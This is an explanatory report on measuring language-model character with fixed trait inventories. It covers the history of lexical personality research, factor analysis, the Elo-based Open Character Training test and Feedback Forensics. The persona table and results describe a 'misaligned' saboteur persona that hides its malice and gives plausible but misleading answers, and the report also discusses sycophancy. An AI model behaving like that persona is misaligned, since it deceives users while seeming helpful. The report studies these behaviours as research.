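# Fixed trait inventories for measuring character and style in language models

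## Traits, inventories and the words they are drawn from

A fixed trait inventory is a list of traits chosen in advance. Researchers score a language model on these traits to describe its character. The entries are usually ordinary adjectives such as "formal", "sycophantic" or "verbose". Researchers use the scores to compare models and to see how training has changed a single model.

Suppose a company retrains its chatbot to be more curious. It puts the same 200 questions to both the old and new versions, and a second language model rates every response from 1 to 10 on five traits: formal, verbose, sycophantic, curious and blunt. The average for "curious" rises from 4 to 7, "formal" drops from 6 to 5, and the other three do not change. The company concludes that the training worked and had one small side effect. But if the new version also invents sources more often, the company will not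 learn this from the averages, because none of the five traits covers it.

In this report, a *trait* is a lasting tendency in how a model responds, such as slipping into Latin unprompted, rather than an ability, such as writing Latin verse. *Style* covers the traits of surface manner, such as length, formatting and tone. *Character* is the whole pattern of a model's traits, including its apparent values and dispositions. The *inventory* is the fixed list of traits on which a model is scored, and the *trait pool* is the larger set of words or descriptions from which that list is drawn. In the example, the inventory has five entries, and inventing sources is an *unlisted trait*.

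Trait inventories draw on large pools of words. One such pool, *Personality Trait Descriptors* (2022), has 2,818 English adjectives, with data on how many American adults know each one. Even a long inventory for language models, such as the 144 traits of the Open Character Training project, is about a twentieth of that size.

### How a model gets its character

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text by writers of many temperaments. The resulting model has no settled character and will continue a text in the same style, whether it is a sermon or an insult.

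Later training, or post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations, then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts the model towards responses that human raters prefer. This shapes the model's character whether or not anyone intends it. If raters favor long and flattering answers, the model will tend to become long-winded and flattering.

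Character training is the deliberate part. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes it as the portion of post-training that works on a model's personality, values and manner. The developers begin with an intended character, which they may write down as a constitution. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlined one procedure in an interview that Lambert quotes:

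1. Researchers write descriptions of the traits they want, some short and some richer.
2. The model generates questions that users might ask and to which a given trait is relevant.
3. The model answers those questions and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the description.

The rankings then replace human ratings in training. Askell called this a variant of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method of training a model on its own judgments of how well responses follow written principles. Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3, to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Its researchers still checked closely how each trait changed the model's behavior. Some of the work is more routine, such as removing stock openings like "Certainly" from the training data.

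One case in the chapter shows why character needs its own measurements. Researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, towards several personalities and asked each version where to buy steroids. Every version refused in its own manner, so a test that recorded only refusals would have rated them identical. According to Lambert, the public literature on character training was still thin in mid-2026, nobody had established its main trade-offs, and standard benchmarks often miss the small personality changes that laboratories make over time. Trait inventories are one attempt to measure what those benchmarks miss.

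### From a dictionary to a short list

Thousands of words describe character, and no one can rate a person on all of them. Psychologists faced this problem long before it arose with language models, and they started from the lexical hypothesis. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) states it as the claim that the most important individual differences in human dealings will come to be encoded as single terms in some or all languages. *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* (Saucier, 1997) adds that the more important an attribute is, the more fully the language represents it. On this view, a dictionary records the differences in character that speakers have found important over centuries.

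Francis Galton made the first count in 1884. He looked through many pages of Roget's Thesaurus and estimated that it held a full thousand words expressive of character, according to *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf* (Karl and Fischer, 2026). Later researchers counted the words properly, then began to shorten the lists. The table combines the histories in *Big-Five Model* (Johnson, 2017) and *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) with Norman's original report, *2800 Personality Trait Descriptors* (1967).

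| Who and when | What was left | Rule that removed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Allport and Odbert, 1936 | 17,953 words | Keep every current dictionary word that can distinguish one person's behavior from another's |
| Allport and Odbert, 1936 | 4,504 words | Drop temporary states (4,541), social evaluations (5,226), and abilities, physical features and other miscellany (3,682) |
| Cattell, 1940s | 171 clusters | Merge synonyms and pair opposites; add some technical terms |
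| Cattell, 1940s | 35 clusters | Merge clusters with highly correlated ratings; drop others by judgment |
| Norman, 1967 | about 2,800 words | Start again from 18,125 words; drop the obscure, vague, physical and purely evaluative, then states, social roles and awkward forms |
| Norman, 1967 | 1,431 words | Drop words that students had trouble understanding |
| Goldberg, 1990 | 475 adjectives in 131 synonym sets | Keep only very common adjectives |
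| Goldberg, 1992 | 100 adjectives | Keep only adjectives that mark a single factor |

Raymond Cattell made the most drastic cut. John and colleagues say he dropped more than 99 percent of the trait words, mainly because of the cost of analyzing large sets of variables before computers. His procedure was also hard to repeat. Cattell asked acquaintances of 100 adults to rate those adults on the 171 clusters, and his team calculated the correlations on adding machines. The table was so large that they spread it on a gymnasium floor and crawled over it looking for high values. They treated clusters that correlated above 0.83 as identical and grouped together those that correlated between 0.45 and 0.83. That left 67 or 69 clusters, depending on the publication. Johnson reports that Cattell reduced these to the final set over some time, largely by looking at the clusters and thinking about their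 content.

Warren Norman distrusted the result and went back to the dictionary. His rules are easier to inspect because the report counts the words excluded under each one. It lists 3,606 words as too obscure, 4,796 as too vague or metaphorical, 882 as merely physical, and 760 as purely evaluative ("horrid") or mere quantifiers. The staff excluded a word only if one member proposed it and at least two of the other three agreed, and they kept doubtful words. The evaluative rule matters because much of what people want to know about a person or a model is whether they are any good. Norman excluded evaluative words because they convey approval or disapproval without indicating the reason for it.

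### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

Even 100 adjectives are too many to think about at once, and many of them overlap. Factor analysis and principal component analysis (PCA) are related methods that start from the correlations among a long list of scores and replace the list with a few dimensions.

Suppose raters score several hundred people on four words: talkative, sociable, tidy and punctual. Talkative and sociable correlate at 0.6, tidy and punctual at 0.5, and every other pair at zero. If we rescale each word's scores to a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. PCA finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. In this example, that sum, the first component, gives equal weight to talkative and sociable and none to the others. Its variance is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, or 40 percent of the total.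 The next component, uncorrelated with the first, combines tidy and punctual and has a variance of 1.5. Two numbers per person therefore account for 77.5 percent of the variance in the original four scores.

A word's *loading* on a component is its correlation with that component. In the example, talkative and sociable each load 0.89 on the larger component, and tidy and punctual each load 0.87 on the other.

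Factor analysis differs in what it tries to explain. It treats each score as a shared part plus a remainder peculiar to that word:

score = loading × factor + remainder

Only the shared part has to account for the correlations. If talkative and sociable load equally on one factor, the product of their loadings must equal their correlation of 0.6, so each loading is √0.6, or about 0.77. This is lower than the PCA figure because PCA also includes some of the variance specific to each word.

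Researchers then usually rotate the solution, turning the axes so that each word loads heavily on as few factors as possible. Orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotation lets them correlate and tends to produce more of them. Finally, researchers name the factors by interpretation, because the mathematics doesn't determine the names. In one of Norman's student samples from 1963, four scales loaded heavily on the same factor: talkative–silent (0.90), sociable–reclusive (0.86), adventurous–cautious (0.79) and frank–secretive (0.78). Norman looked for their common theme and called the factor Extroversion.

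### Five factors or six

Cattell used oblique rotation on the 35 clusters and reported 12 factors, which others could not reproduce. In 1949, Donald Fiske found five factors in a simplified version of 22 of Cattell's variables. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, two psychologists working for the US Air Force, found the same five in eight data sets. Norman confirmed them in 1963, but he used 20 scales chosen to represent those factors. Lewis Goldberg ran a more demanding test. He had students rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, sorted the ratings into 75 categories that Norman had drawn up by meaning, and again obtained five factors.

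The Big Five are Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Emotional Stability (or, reversed, Neuroticism), and a fifth factor that some researchers call Intellect and others Openness to Experience. Goldberg chose the name "Big Five" to convey how broad each factor is. Each covers many narrower traits, so a person's five scores do not show which narrower traits produced them.

The main rival to the five-factor model is HEXACO, named after its six factors: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. The added factor, Honesty-Humility, sets sincerity and modesty against deceit and greed. The five factors became harder to find once researchers moved beyond English, Dutch and German. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* traces how work on Hungarian, then Italian and French, pointed to a six-factor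 structure. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO personality factors in the indigenous personality lexicons*, also recovered six factors from 449 English adjectives, which they had selected by how often people use them to describe personality. Defenders of the five-factor model reply that it is simpler and that Honesty-Humility tends to split off from a broad Agreeableness factor. A separate scale for honesty matters to anyone who wants to score a language model.

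### How the words and the subjects shape the result

The four-word example shows why such disputes are hard to settle. If "chatty" replaces "punctual" and correlates at 0.6 with both "talkative" and "sociable", the variance of the sociability component grows to 2.2. "Tidy" is left as a component of its own, with a variance of exactly 1. A common rule of thumb keeps only components with a variance above 1, so the summary omits tidiness even though the people are as tidy or untidy as before.

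The same four words would correlate differently if half of the raters described someone they like and half someone they dislike. Raters would apply all four compliments to people they like and few of them to people they dislike, so words that were uncorrelated would begin to correlate. If the zero correlations rise to 0.4 and the others stay the same, the largest component has a variance of 2.35 and draws on all four words, while the next falls to 0.75, so one dimension of general likeability replaces the original two.

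Both effects appear in real data. Saucier took 500 of the most familiar English adjectives for people, had 15 judges classify them, and analyzed 700 self-ratings and 201 ratings of acquaintances. Words for lasting dispositions produced the Big Five, whether or not words for temporary states were included. A wider set, with social evaluations and words for appearance added, produced two additional stable factors. One was Attractiveness, and the other resembled a factor that earlier researchers had called Negative Valence, with words like "evil" and "vicious". Saucier also notes that descriptors tend to merge into three large factors when raters describe a mix of people they like and people they dislike.

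Cattell replaced the words about intellect with an intelligence test, which affected the fifth factor for decades. The factor was based on the remaining words, such as "polished" and "artistically sensitive", so Tupes and Christal called it Culture. Goldberg explains that when later researchers put the intellect words back, Intellect was clearly the better label.

In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) chose 57 scales to represent common trait terms and found some variant of the Big Five in all seven of their data sets, so the five factors are not arbitrary. But the three largest factors are more robust than the other two, and several attempts to find the same five factors outside Western cultures have failed.

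Language models offer a way around the limits on how many words people will rate, and two studies that used them got different results. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, placed each of 435 familiar adjectives in a sentence about someone's personality, with two blanks beside it, and used a model's internal representation of the blanks in place of human ratings. They compared the resulting factors with those from a survey that used the same words. The three largest factors matched with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Under the paper's guideline, two factors need a coefficient of at least 0.85 to count as even fairly similar. Neuroticism and Openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

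*Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability that models assigned to each of 100 adjectives as a description of the writer of a personal story. Five components explained 74.3 percent of the variance, and the researchers matched them one to one with the Big Five. This is weaker support for the Big Five than it appears, because one would expect five factors from the material used. The adjectives were Goldberg's 100, selected because they mark the Big Five, and the stories were written by GPT-4 under instructions to write as people with given Big Five traits. In the human ratings of the 435 words, which researchers had picked for familiarity alone, five components explained 22.4 percent of the variance.

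The age of a list matters too. Karl and Fischer asked 317 students for words they would use to describe people high or low on each of the Big Five. After dropping rare words and ties, they had 671 terms. They compared these with 405 clear markers from Goldberg's list of 1,710 adjectives, which is about 40 years old. The two sets shared about a fifth of their terms. The students also wrote a description of themselves and filled in a standard questionnaire, so Karl and Fischer could test how well counts of each set's words in the descriptions tracked the questionnaire scores.

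For terms at the high end of each trait, the students' own list did better, with an average correlation of 0.194 against 0.124 for the old list. The difference was statistically significant for Conscientiousness (0.18 against 0.04) and Openness (0.24 against 0.06). The old list was slightly ahead for Agreeableness, and for terms at the low end the new list did no better on average. Even a correlation of 0.194 corresponds to less than 4 percent of the variance. The new list was also much longer for Openness, with 143 terms against 22, and its terms came from the same students who wrote the texts. A list made for a particular sample can therefore do better than an existing one, but the margin here is modest and may be partly due to the new list's length.

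In the same study, the students assigned "honest" equally often to high Agreeableness, low Agreeableness and low Openness. The researchers dropped every tied word, so they removed "honest" from the list. Their rule considered only whether a word fitted a single factor, regardless of whether the trait mattered.

### Ways of scoring a model

Researchers have four main ways to measure a list of traits in a language model.

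- **Self-report:** the model answers questions about its own traits, as when researchers give it a Big Five test written for people.
- **Judged responses:** the model answers ordinary prompts, and a judge, usually another language model, rates how strongly each response shows a trait.
- **Pairwise choice:** the model chooses between two traits, or a judge chooses between two responses, and the researchers convert many such choices into an Elo score, a rating of the kind that chess players have.
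- **Internal activations:** researchers average the model's internal activity over responses that show a trait, subtract the average over responses that suppress it, and use the resulting direction, a persona vector, to measure how far new activity leans towards the trait.

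## The 144 traits of Open Character Training

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) is the first open implementation of character training, and it scores models by pairwise choice on an inventory of 144 trait words. The team trained three small models towards eleven different characters and used the inventory to measure what had changed in each. In 2026 a second group ran the same test with the same words on nine frontier models.

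### Eleven personas and their constitutions

The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The researchers wrote a constitution by hand for each intended character, which they call a persona. Each constitution is usually a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I always do what is best for humanity." Anthropic's 2023 constitution instead contained instructions for comparing two responses.

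| Persona | Intended character | One statement from its constitution, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | Witty; pokes holes in nonsense | I answer obvious questions with exaggerated sarcasm |
| Humorous | Warm, with light jokes and banter | I find some levity even in serious topics |
| Remorseful | Timid and over-apologetic | I take the blame even when the user is at fault |
| Nonchalant | Relaxed; few things are a big deal | I shrug off minor errors |
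| Impulsive | Blurts out quick takes | I change the subject on a whim |
| Sycophantic | Flatters and always agrees | I switch to the user's view at the first disagreement |
| Mathematical | Precise and fond of patterns | I bring mathematical analogies into everyday topics |
| Poetic | Uses metaphor and rhyme | I sometimes talk in rhythm or soft rhyme |
| Flourishing | Candid and ethical; puts humanity first | I am direct even when the truth is hard to hear |
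| Loving | Gentle, with love for all living beings | I avoid harshness and judgment |
| Misaligned | A saboteur behind a helpful manner | I avoid anything that would reveal my malice at once |

Training had two stages. In the first, a larger "teacher" model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in persona with the constitution in its context, while the "student" model being trained answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to make the teacher's answers more likely relative to the student's own. The prompts came from a general dataset and from a set of about 500 for each persona. In the second stage, the student wrote 10,000 answers to questions about its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these answers and conversations.

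### The trait test

Maiya and colleagues did not want to rely on self-reports, because earlier studies had found only a weak correlation between a chatbot's questionnaire answers and the personality that people perceive in it. They looked for *revealed preferences* instead, meaning preferences that one infers from choices. The test runs as follows:

1. The researchers draw two words at random from the list, say "pedantic" and "supportive", and put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The model must pick one and respond in that manner throughout, without naming or justifying its choice.
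2. The model answers a user prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
3. A judge, again GLM 4.5 Air, reads the response and names the trait that the model chose.
4. After 25,000 such judgments, the researchers convert the results into an Elo score for each word.

Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, compares the procedure to a tournament of thousands of head-to-head matches in which the chosen trait wins. Lambert, one of the project's four authors, expects tests of this kind to become common.

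The researchers ran the test with three wordings of the instruction, which told the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like it, or a trait at random. The random version is a control. If a model followed it perfectly, all 144 scores would differ only by chance. Any larger spread comes from a bias towards certain words that the instruction did not remove, or from the judge.

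Many of the 144 words describe manner ("formal", "casual", "concise", "verbose", "blunt", "indirect"). Others describe temperament ("calm", "anxious", "impatient", "playful") or ways of thinking ("analytical", "intuitive", "skeptical", "credulous"). A few describe moral character, such as "ethical", "humble" and "arrogant". Seven of the eleven persona names are on the list, including "sycophantic" and "poetic". Maiya and colleagues say the list is not comprehensive but "a broad subset" that gives a general picture of interaction styles.

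Some entries, such as "universal", "organic" and "learning", are hard to imagine as ways of answering a question. Others are near-synonyms, such as "systematic", "methodical" and "structured", or "academic", "scholarly" and "intellectual". Like "talkative" and "chatty" in the earlier example, these tend to move together. If a model becomes more orderly, three or four words may climb the ranking at once, and a reader who looks only at the top five may mistake one change for several.

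### From choices to Elo scores

An Elo score predicts the result of a contest from the gap between two ratings. If trait A leads trait B by *d* points, then

probability that the model chooses A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no gap, the probability is 50 percent. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 76 percent. A lead of 400 points gives 91 percent.

In the version familiar from chess, the ratings change after every contest:

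new score = old score + K × (result − predicted probability)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one contest can move a score. With K = 32, a common value in chess, the trait with the 200-point lead gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, if it wins as expected, and loses about 24 if it doesn't. The other trait's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average over all traits never changes. In Open Character Training the scores center on about 1000.

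The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* covers Elo as a method for results that arrive one at a time. Because Elo updates the ratings after each result, the final scores depend somewhat on the order of the contests. The course also teaches an alternative, maximum likelihood estimation for the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo on a different scale and can fit all the results together.

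The number of judgments limits how finely the test can separate traits. The 144 words form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs, so 25,000 judgments cover each pair two to three times on average. Each word appears in about 25,000 × 2 / 144 = 347 comparisons, which is enough to estimate its standing among all the words but not against any particular one. For a word that wins about half its comparisons with equally rated words, the standard error is roughly 19 points at best. Two words need to be about 50 points apart before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

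The scores are also purely relative. The formula uses only the difference between two traits' scores, so adding 100 points to every score wouldn't change any prediction. If training made a model exaggerate whatever manner it adopts, so that its formal answers became stiffer and its playful ones sillier, it could still choose between traits exactly as before, in which case all 144 scores would stay the same.

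A word's score can rise even when its appeal to the model has not changed. Suppose training lowers the appeal of 20 words by 300 points each and leaves the other 124 alone. Because the average must stay at 1000, each of the 124 rises by about 42 points. A table of before-and-after scores would show a small gain for "historical" or "technical" that came entirely from the reduced appeal of other words.

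The researchers offer only the words on the list, so no other word can win a contest. The chatbot in this report's opening example, which began to invent sources, would get the same results as before unless that habit also affected its choices among the 144 words.

Finally, the model chooses between traits under an instruction that ordinary users don't give. A model may pick "concise" over "verbose" nearly every time and still write long answers without that instruction. The Elo score measures which traits a model adopts when told to choose, so it isn't enough on its own to establish the model's everyday character.

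### What changed in the three models

Before character training, the three models preferred different traits. Qwen tended to choose "methodical" and "formal", while Llama more often chose "colloquial". Gemma favored "excitable" and "enthusiastic", and its top trait was "anxious" when it was told to choose the one it would most like to adopt. Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the three models' trait rankings, it averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

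Before training, most scores were near 1000. Afterwards, the distributions were wider and flatter, with stronger likes and dislikes. Maiya and colleagues describe the trained assistant as more "opinionated".

These two results are related. When most scores are close to 1000, an error of 20 points can move a word many places up or down, which lowers the correlation between rankings. The same errors matter less once the scores spread out, so some of the rise from 0.44 to 0.87 may come from less noise in the rankings. The three students also learned "loving" by imitating the same teacher's answers. Still, the high correlation of 0.87 between models from three different companies is good evidence that the training overrode much of what had distinguished them.

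The flourishing and loving personas are the best test of whether the inventory can separate similar characters. Both raised broadly positive traits and lowered negative ones such as "arrogant", but the flourishing model moved further towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving model became more contemplative and gentle. According to Lambert, "gentle" and "harmonious" gained the most under the loving persona. These differences match the constitutions, since the flourishing one calls for hard truths and the loving one for avoiding harshness. The researchers suggest using such comparisons to adjust a constitution's wording.

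The misaligned persona showed the opposite pattern, becoming more "argumentative" and less "remorseful." These traits barely describe a saboteur, but the list has no better-fitting word, such as "deceptive" or "malicious."

The constitutions describe only the desired behavior, yet the opposite traits fell in all cases. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns the spirit of a constitution as well as its letter. But some traits have to fall whenever others rise, so a drop in a random selection of traits would mean nothing. The drop is evidence because the traits that fell were mostly the ones a reader of the constitution would have guessed.

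Open Character Training also reports changes, found by reading responses, that the trait words describe poorly or not at all. Before training, Llama kept writing haikus about winter, twilight and moonlight. It still did so after the first stage of humorous training, but after the second stage it wrote one about thoughts as popcorn. The flourishing version of Llama began to soften its direct answers with personal remarks about caring for the user's health. "Gentle" or "indirect" might partly describe that change, but no trait on the list describes a fondness for moonlight. Both observations come from informal testing, so they show that such changes occur but not how common they are.

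Standard benchmarks showed other changes. Under the misaligned persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 67.4 to 53.9 percent. The constitution for that persona calls for plausible but misleading information, so the researchers think the drop may be by design, in which case this test of ability also registered a trait. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, Qwen fell from 54.7 percent to 47.9 under the flourishing persona and 47.4 under the loving one, although the researchers describe the misaligned persona as the only source of notable losses. The standard errors are a little over one point. Llama and Gemma showed no comparable drop.

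### The persona classifier

The trait test does not measure how well a character holds up under pressure, so Maiya and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict which of the eleven personas produced a response. They built it on ModernBERT, a small model for analyzing text, and trained one version for each of the three language models because the models expressed the personas differently.

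The training material came from four ways of producing a persona: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering (adding a persona's direction to the model's internal activations as it writes), the first stage of character training alone, and both stages together. The researchers collected responses to 500 prompts under each method. They then repeated the prompts with one of eight added instructions, such as a demand to drop all role-play and respond naturally, and counted the character as intact if the classifier could still recognize the persona.

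System prompts did badly, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. Fine-tuning gave the best average results, and both stages together did better than the first alone.

In a second experiment, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the fine-tuned model then answered the follow-up "Tell me more." This gave the fine-tuned model an example of ordinary assistant behavior in its context. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the classifier recognized the personas. The score has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of each persona's responses that it finds.

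| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The classifier needs no trait words, but it must assign every response to one persona from a fixed list of eleven. It has no label for a plain assistant or an unintended character. It therefore measures how easily one can tell the personas apart, and some are easy to spot from surface cues. A remorseful model that kept apologizing but stopped doubting its abilities might still get the right label. Lambert wrote in 2025 that the method needed more investment but was the best available for now, because no other evaluations of character training existed.

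### One model as teacher and judge

GLM 4.5 Air wrote the answers that the students learned to imitate, and it also judged which traits the students showed. If it treated always ending with a question as a sign of gentleness, the students would learn to end their answers that way and score higher on "gentle", whether or not a person would call the answers gentle. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend using human raters and repeating the evaluation with other judges.

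A later study of other models, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), gives some idea of what human raters might find. Four people rated 100 responses from models instructed to show one end of a trait scale. The raters saw the scenario, the response and the two opposite words, but not the instruction or the model judge's score. They saw a clear lean towards one end in 79 percent of the responses. The judge, used only as a coarse filter, discarded some responses in which people saw the intended trait, but rarely kept one that people read as the opposite.

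The result is encouraging evidence that models can express a trait on request, but it also suggests that a sizable share of responses may show neither trait clearly. The judge in Open Character Training has to name one of the two every time. If it guesses at random on a fifth of the responses, a trait that the model chooses 76 percent of the time will appear to win only 71 percent, and a true lead of 200 points will shrink to about 154. Such guesses compress the scores without changing their order much.

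The spread may also be wider after training because the fine-tuned models express traits more distinctly, so the judge guesses less often, even if the models' preferences are no stronger than before. Human ratings of the same responses before and after training could distinguish between the two explanations.

### The same words on frontier models

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) used the same 144 words and made small changes to the procedure. They tested nine models current in early 2026: GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B, Trinity-Mini and a large Qwen3 model. To save money, they mostly used smaller or cheaper versions. They expect the results to hold for the larger ones, but the research they cite concerns capabilities and error rates, and character may not carry over in the same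 way.

Each model had 10,256 single-turn trials, slightly fewer than the number of possible pairs. Each word therefore appeared about 142 times per model, and the standard error of its score rises to at least 29 points. GLM 4.5 Air was again the judge. Krishna and colleagues chose it as the strongest available base model (one without post-training), which they considered relatively unbiased, though they admit that true base models are hard to find. Maiya's group had used a model of the same name as a teacher, and that model follows instructions and reasons before it answers, so the judge may not be neutral.

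"Systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" ranked high for all nine models. "Structured" came first for six models and second, sixth and ninth for the others. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" were among the bottom 15 traits for every model. The Spearman correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.763 over the 36 pairs. It was lowest between Qwen and Trinity (0.636) and highest between Claude and GPT-5.1 (0.906).

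The nine models' rankings agreed most at the top and bottom of the list. The table gives the average standard deviation of a word's rank across the models, so a lower figure means closer agreement.

| Position in the average ranking | Standard deviation of rank | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
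| Below 100 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

The models disagreed most about "poetic" (36.8), "contemplative" (34.9), "simplistic" (34.4) and "playful" (31.1). Krishna and colleagues conclude that models from different developers share a core of traits, and that the traits in the middle of the list give them their distinct personalities.

Sorting words by average rank would produce some extra disagreement in the middle for almost any set of rankings. A word can reach an average rank of 3 only if nearly every model ranks it near the top, so the models must agree closely on the words at either end. A word that half the models rank high and half rank low ends up in the middle. The agreement on "structured" is still a real finding, since nothing forced the models to rank the same word near the top.

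The study also compares 15 "Assistant" traits from the list, such as "precise", "factual" and "focused", with 17 "Creative" traits, such as "poetic", "humorous" and "bold". Every model scored higher on the Assistant traits. GPT-5.1 had the lowest Creative average, 757, meaning it would choose a Creative trait over an average one about 20 percent of the time. Grok, Qwen and Ministral had Creative scores closer to 1000, and Krishna and colleagues call them the more creative models. They also found that these models' scores clustered near the center (a correlation of 0.87).

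That label can mislead. A model that picked between the two words at random would score about 1000 on every trait. Its scores would be the most tightly bunched, so it would count as more creative by this measure than any model with a firm preference for precision. The same would happen to a model that expressed its choices so faintly that the judge had to guess. Krishna and colleagues describe the creative models as having a more neutral identity, which is the safer reading.

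They also ran a principal component analysis of the differences between models, attributed 64.2 percent of the variation to style, and concluded that the models differ more in style than in competence. The list made that outcome likely, because most of its words describe manner and none was included to measure competence.

The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 is closest to the list's original purpose, because it follows a change in one company's models. The two rankings correlate at 0.831, but some words moved far. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th, "structured" rose from 9th to 1st, and "conservative" gained 61 places. "Poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, "idealistic" lost 62 places, and "enthusiastic" lost 47. This fits the complaints of users who found the GPT-5 models colder and more mechanical than GPT-4o. With about 142 contests per word, any one rank is likely to be off by a few places,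 but the 95-place fall of "poetic" is far too large to be chance.

The inventory is less informative about sycophancy. Krishna and colleagues describe GPT-4o as comparatively sycophantic and cite OpenAI's own tests, in which sycophantic responses fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. OpenAI counted flattering responses, whereas the Elo score comes from offering a model the word "sycophantic", which is an insult, beside another word that usually isn't. A model may avoid the insult and still flatter its users. This weakens the claim that the test escapes the problems of self-report, because the behavior being judged still follows from the model's choice of a label.

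Because Krishna and colleagues reused the list, they didn't have to build a new one, and their results can be compared with the earlier ones. The average correlation between frontier models was 0.763, compared with 0.44 between three small models before character training, although the two studies differ in the number of trials and the size of the models. The data are public, so anyone can rescore the 102,560 responses with another judge.

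By reusing the list, Krishna and colleagues also kept its gaps and its judge. They repeat the original statement that the list is not comprehensive, and they name the judge's possible bias and the single-turn format as limitations, but they still treat the scores on the 144 words as a model's personality. Maiya's group used the scores more narrowly, to track the effect of constitutions they had written themselves, so they knew what each persona was supposed to be like and could check the scores against it. Krishna and colleagues had no such description of the frontier models, and their results would miss a trait that all nine models share if no word on the list names it.

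## Feedback Forensics and its list of response styles

The 144-word test shows which traits a model adopts when told to choose. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead scores ordinary responses to prompts that don't mention traits. Its open-source toolkit takes two responses to the same prompt, and for each of 40 traits, a judge picks the response that shows more of it. The paper first came out in September 2025, and a revision has since added newer models and more checks on the judge.

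Feedback Forensics defines a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from other models' and that people don't usually regard as a capability. The definition is broad enough to include bold type and emojis, but it excludes any habit that all the models share.

### How the researchers built the list

Candidate styles came from research papers on model quirks and rater biases, from online discussion of how models differ, and from automatic searches of response data with two tools, Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck. The reference for "uses a more enthusiastic tone", for example, is a Know Your Meme page about GPT-4o "glazing", or flattering, its users.

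Findeis and colleagues had three criteria for keeping a trait: several sources considered it relevant, it performed well in their own experiments, and they thought it could be insightful. They say some traits meet only two. Findeis's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), describes a looser rule, under which a trait needed to meet only one criterion, as long as the list did not already include a similar trait.

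| Category | Traits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 8 | More verbose; more concise; more bold and italics; more emojis |
| Tone | 10 | More polite; friendlier; more formal; more avoidant |
| Engagement and sycophancy | 10 | Compliments the user's question; ends with a follow-up question; agrees even if the user is wrong |
| Safety and harm | 6 | Refuses to answer; suggests illegal activities; includes more ethical considerations |
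| Reasoning and justification | 6 | Makes more confident statements; admits limits or uncertainty more; more factually correct |

Most entries describe something a reader can look for in a text. Readers can more easily agree on whether a response ends with a follow-up question than on whether it is "organic", one of the 144 words in Open Character Training. A few entries fit the definition poorly. For example, most people would call factual correctness a capability.

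The toolkit can also test a user's own list or search for new traits. The researchers used the fixed list in their experiments to compare results across models and datasets. They call it "necessarily incomplete" because the number of possible traits is infinite, and intend it as a default for others to extend. The list consists of quirks that somebody had already noticed. No criterion concerns whether a trait belongs to a character that a developer intends.

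### From picks to a strength score

The measurement has four steps:

1. The researchers collect pairs of responses to the same prompts, usually from two different models.
2. For each trait, the judge picks response A or B, or answers "both" or "none" if it can't choose. It votes on many traits at once, which keeps the cost down.
3. The researchers compare these picks with a second set of choices. To study human preferences, they use the responses that people preferred. To study a model, they use a rule that always chooses that model's response.
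4. They calculate how often the two sets agree, counting only the pairs with a clear pick.

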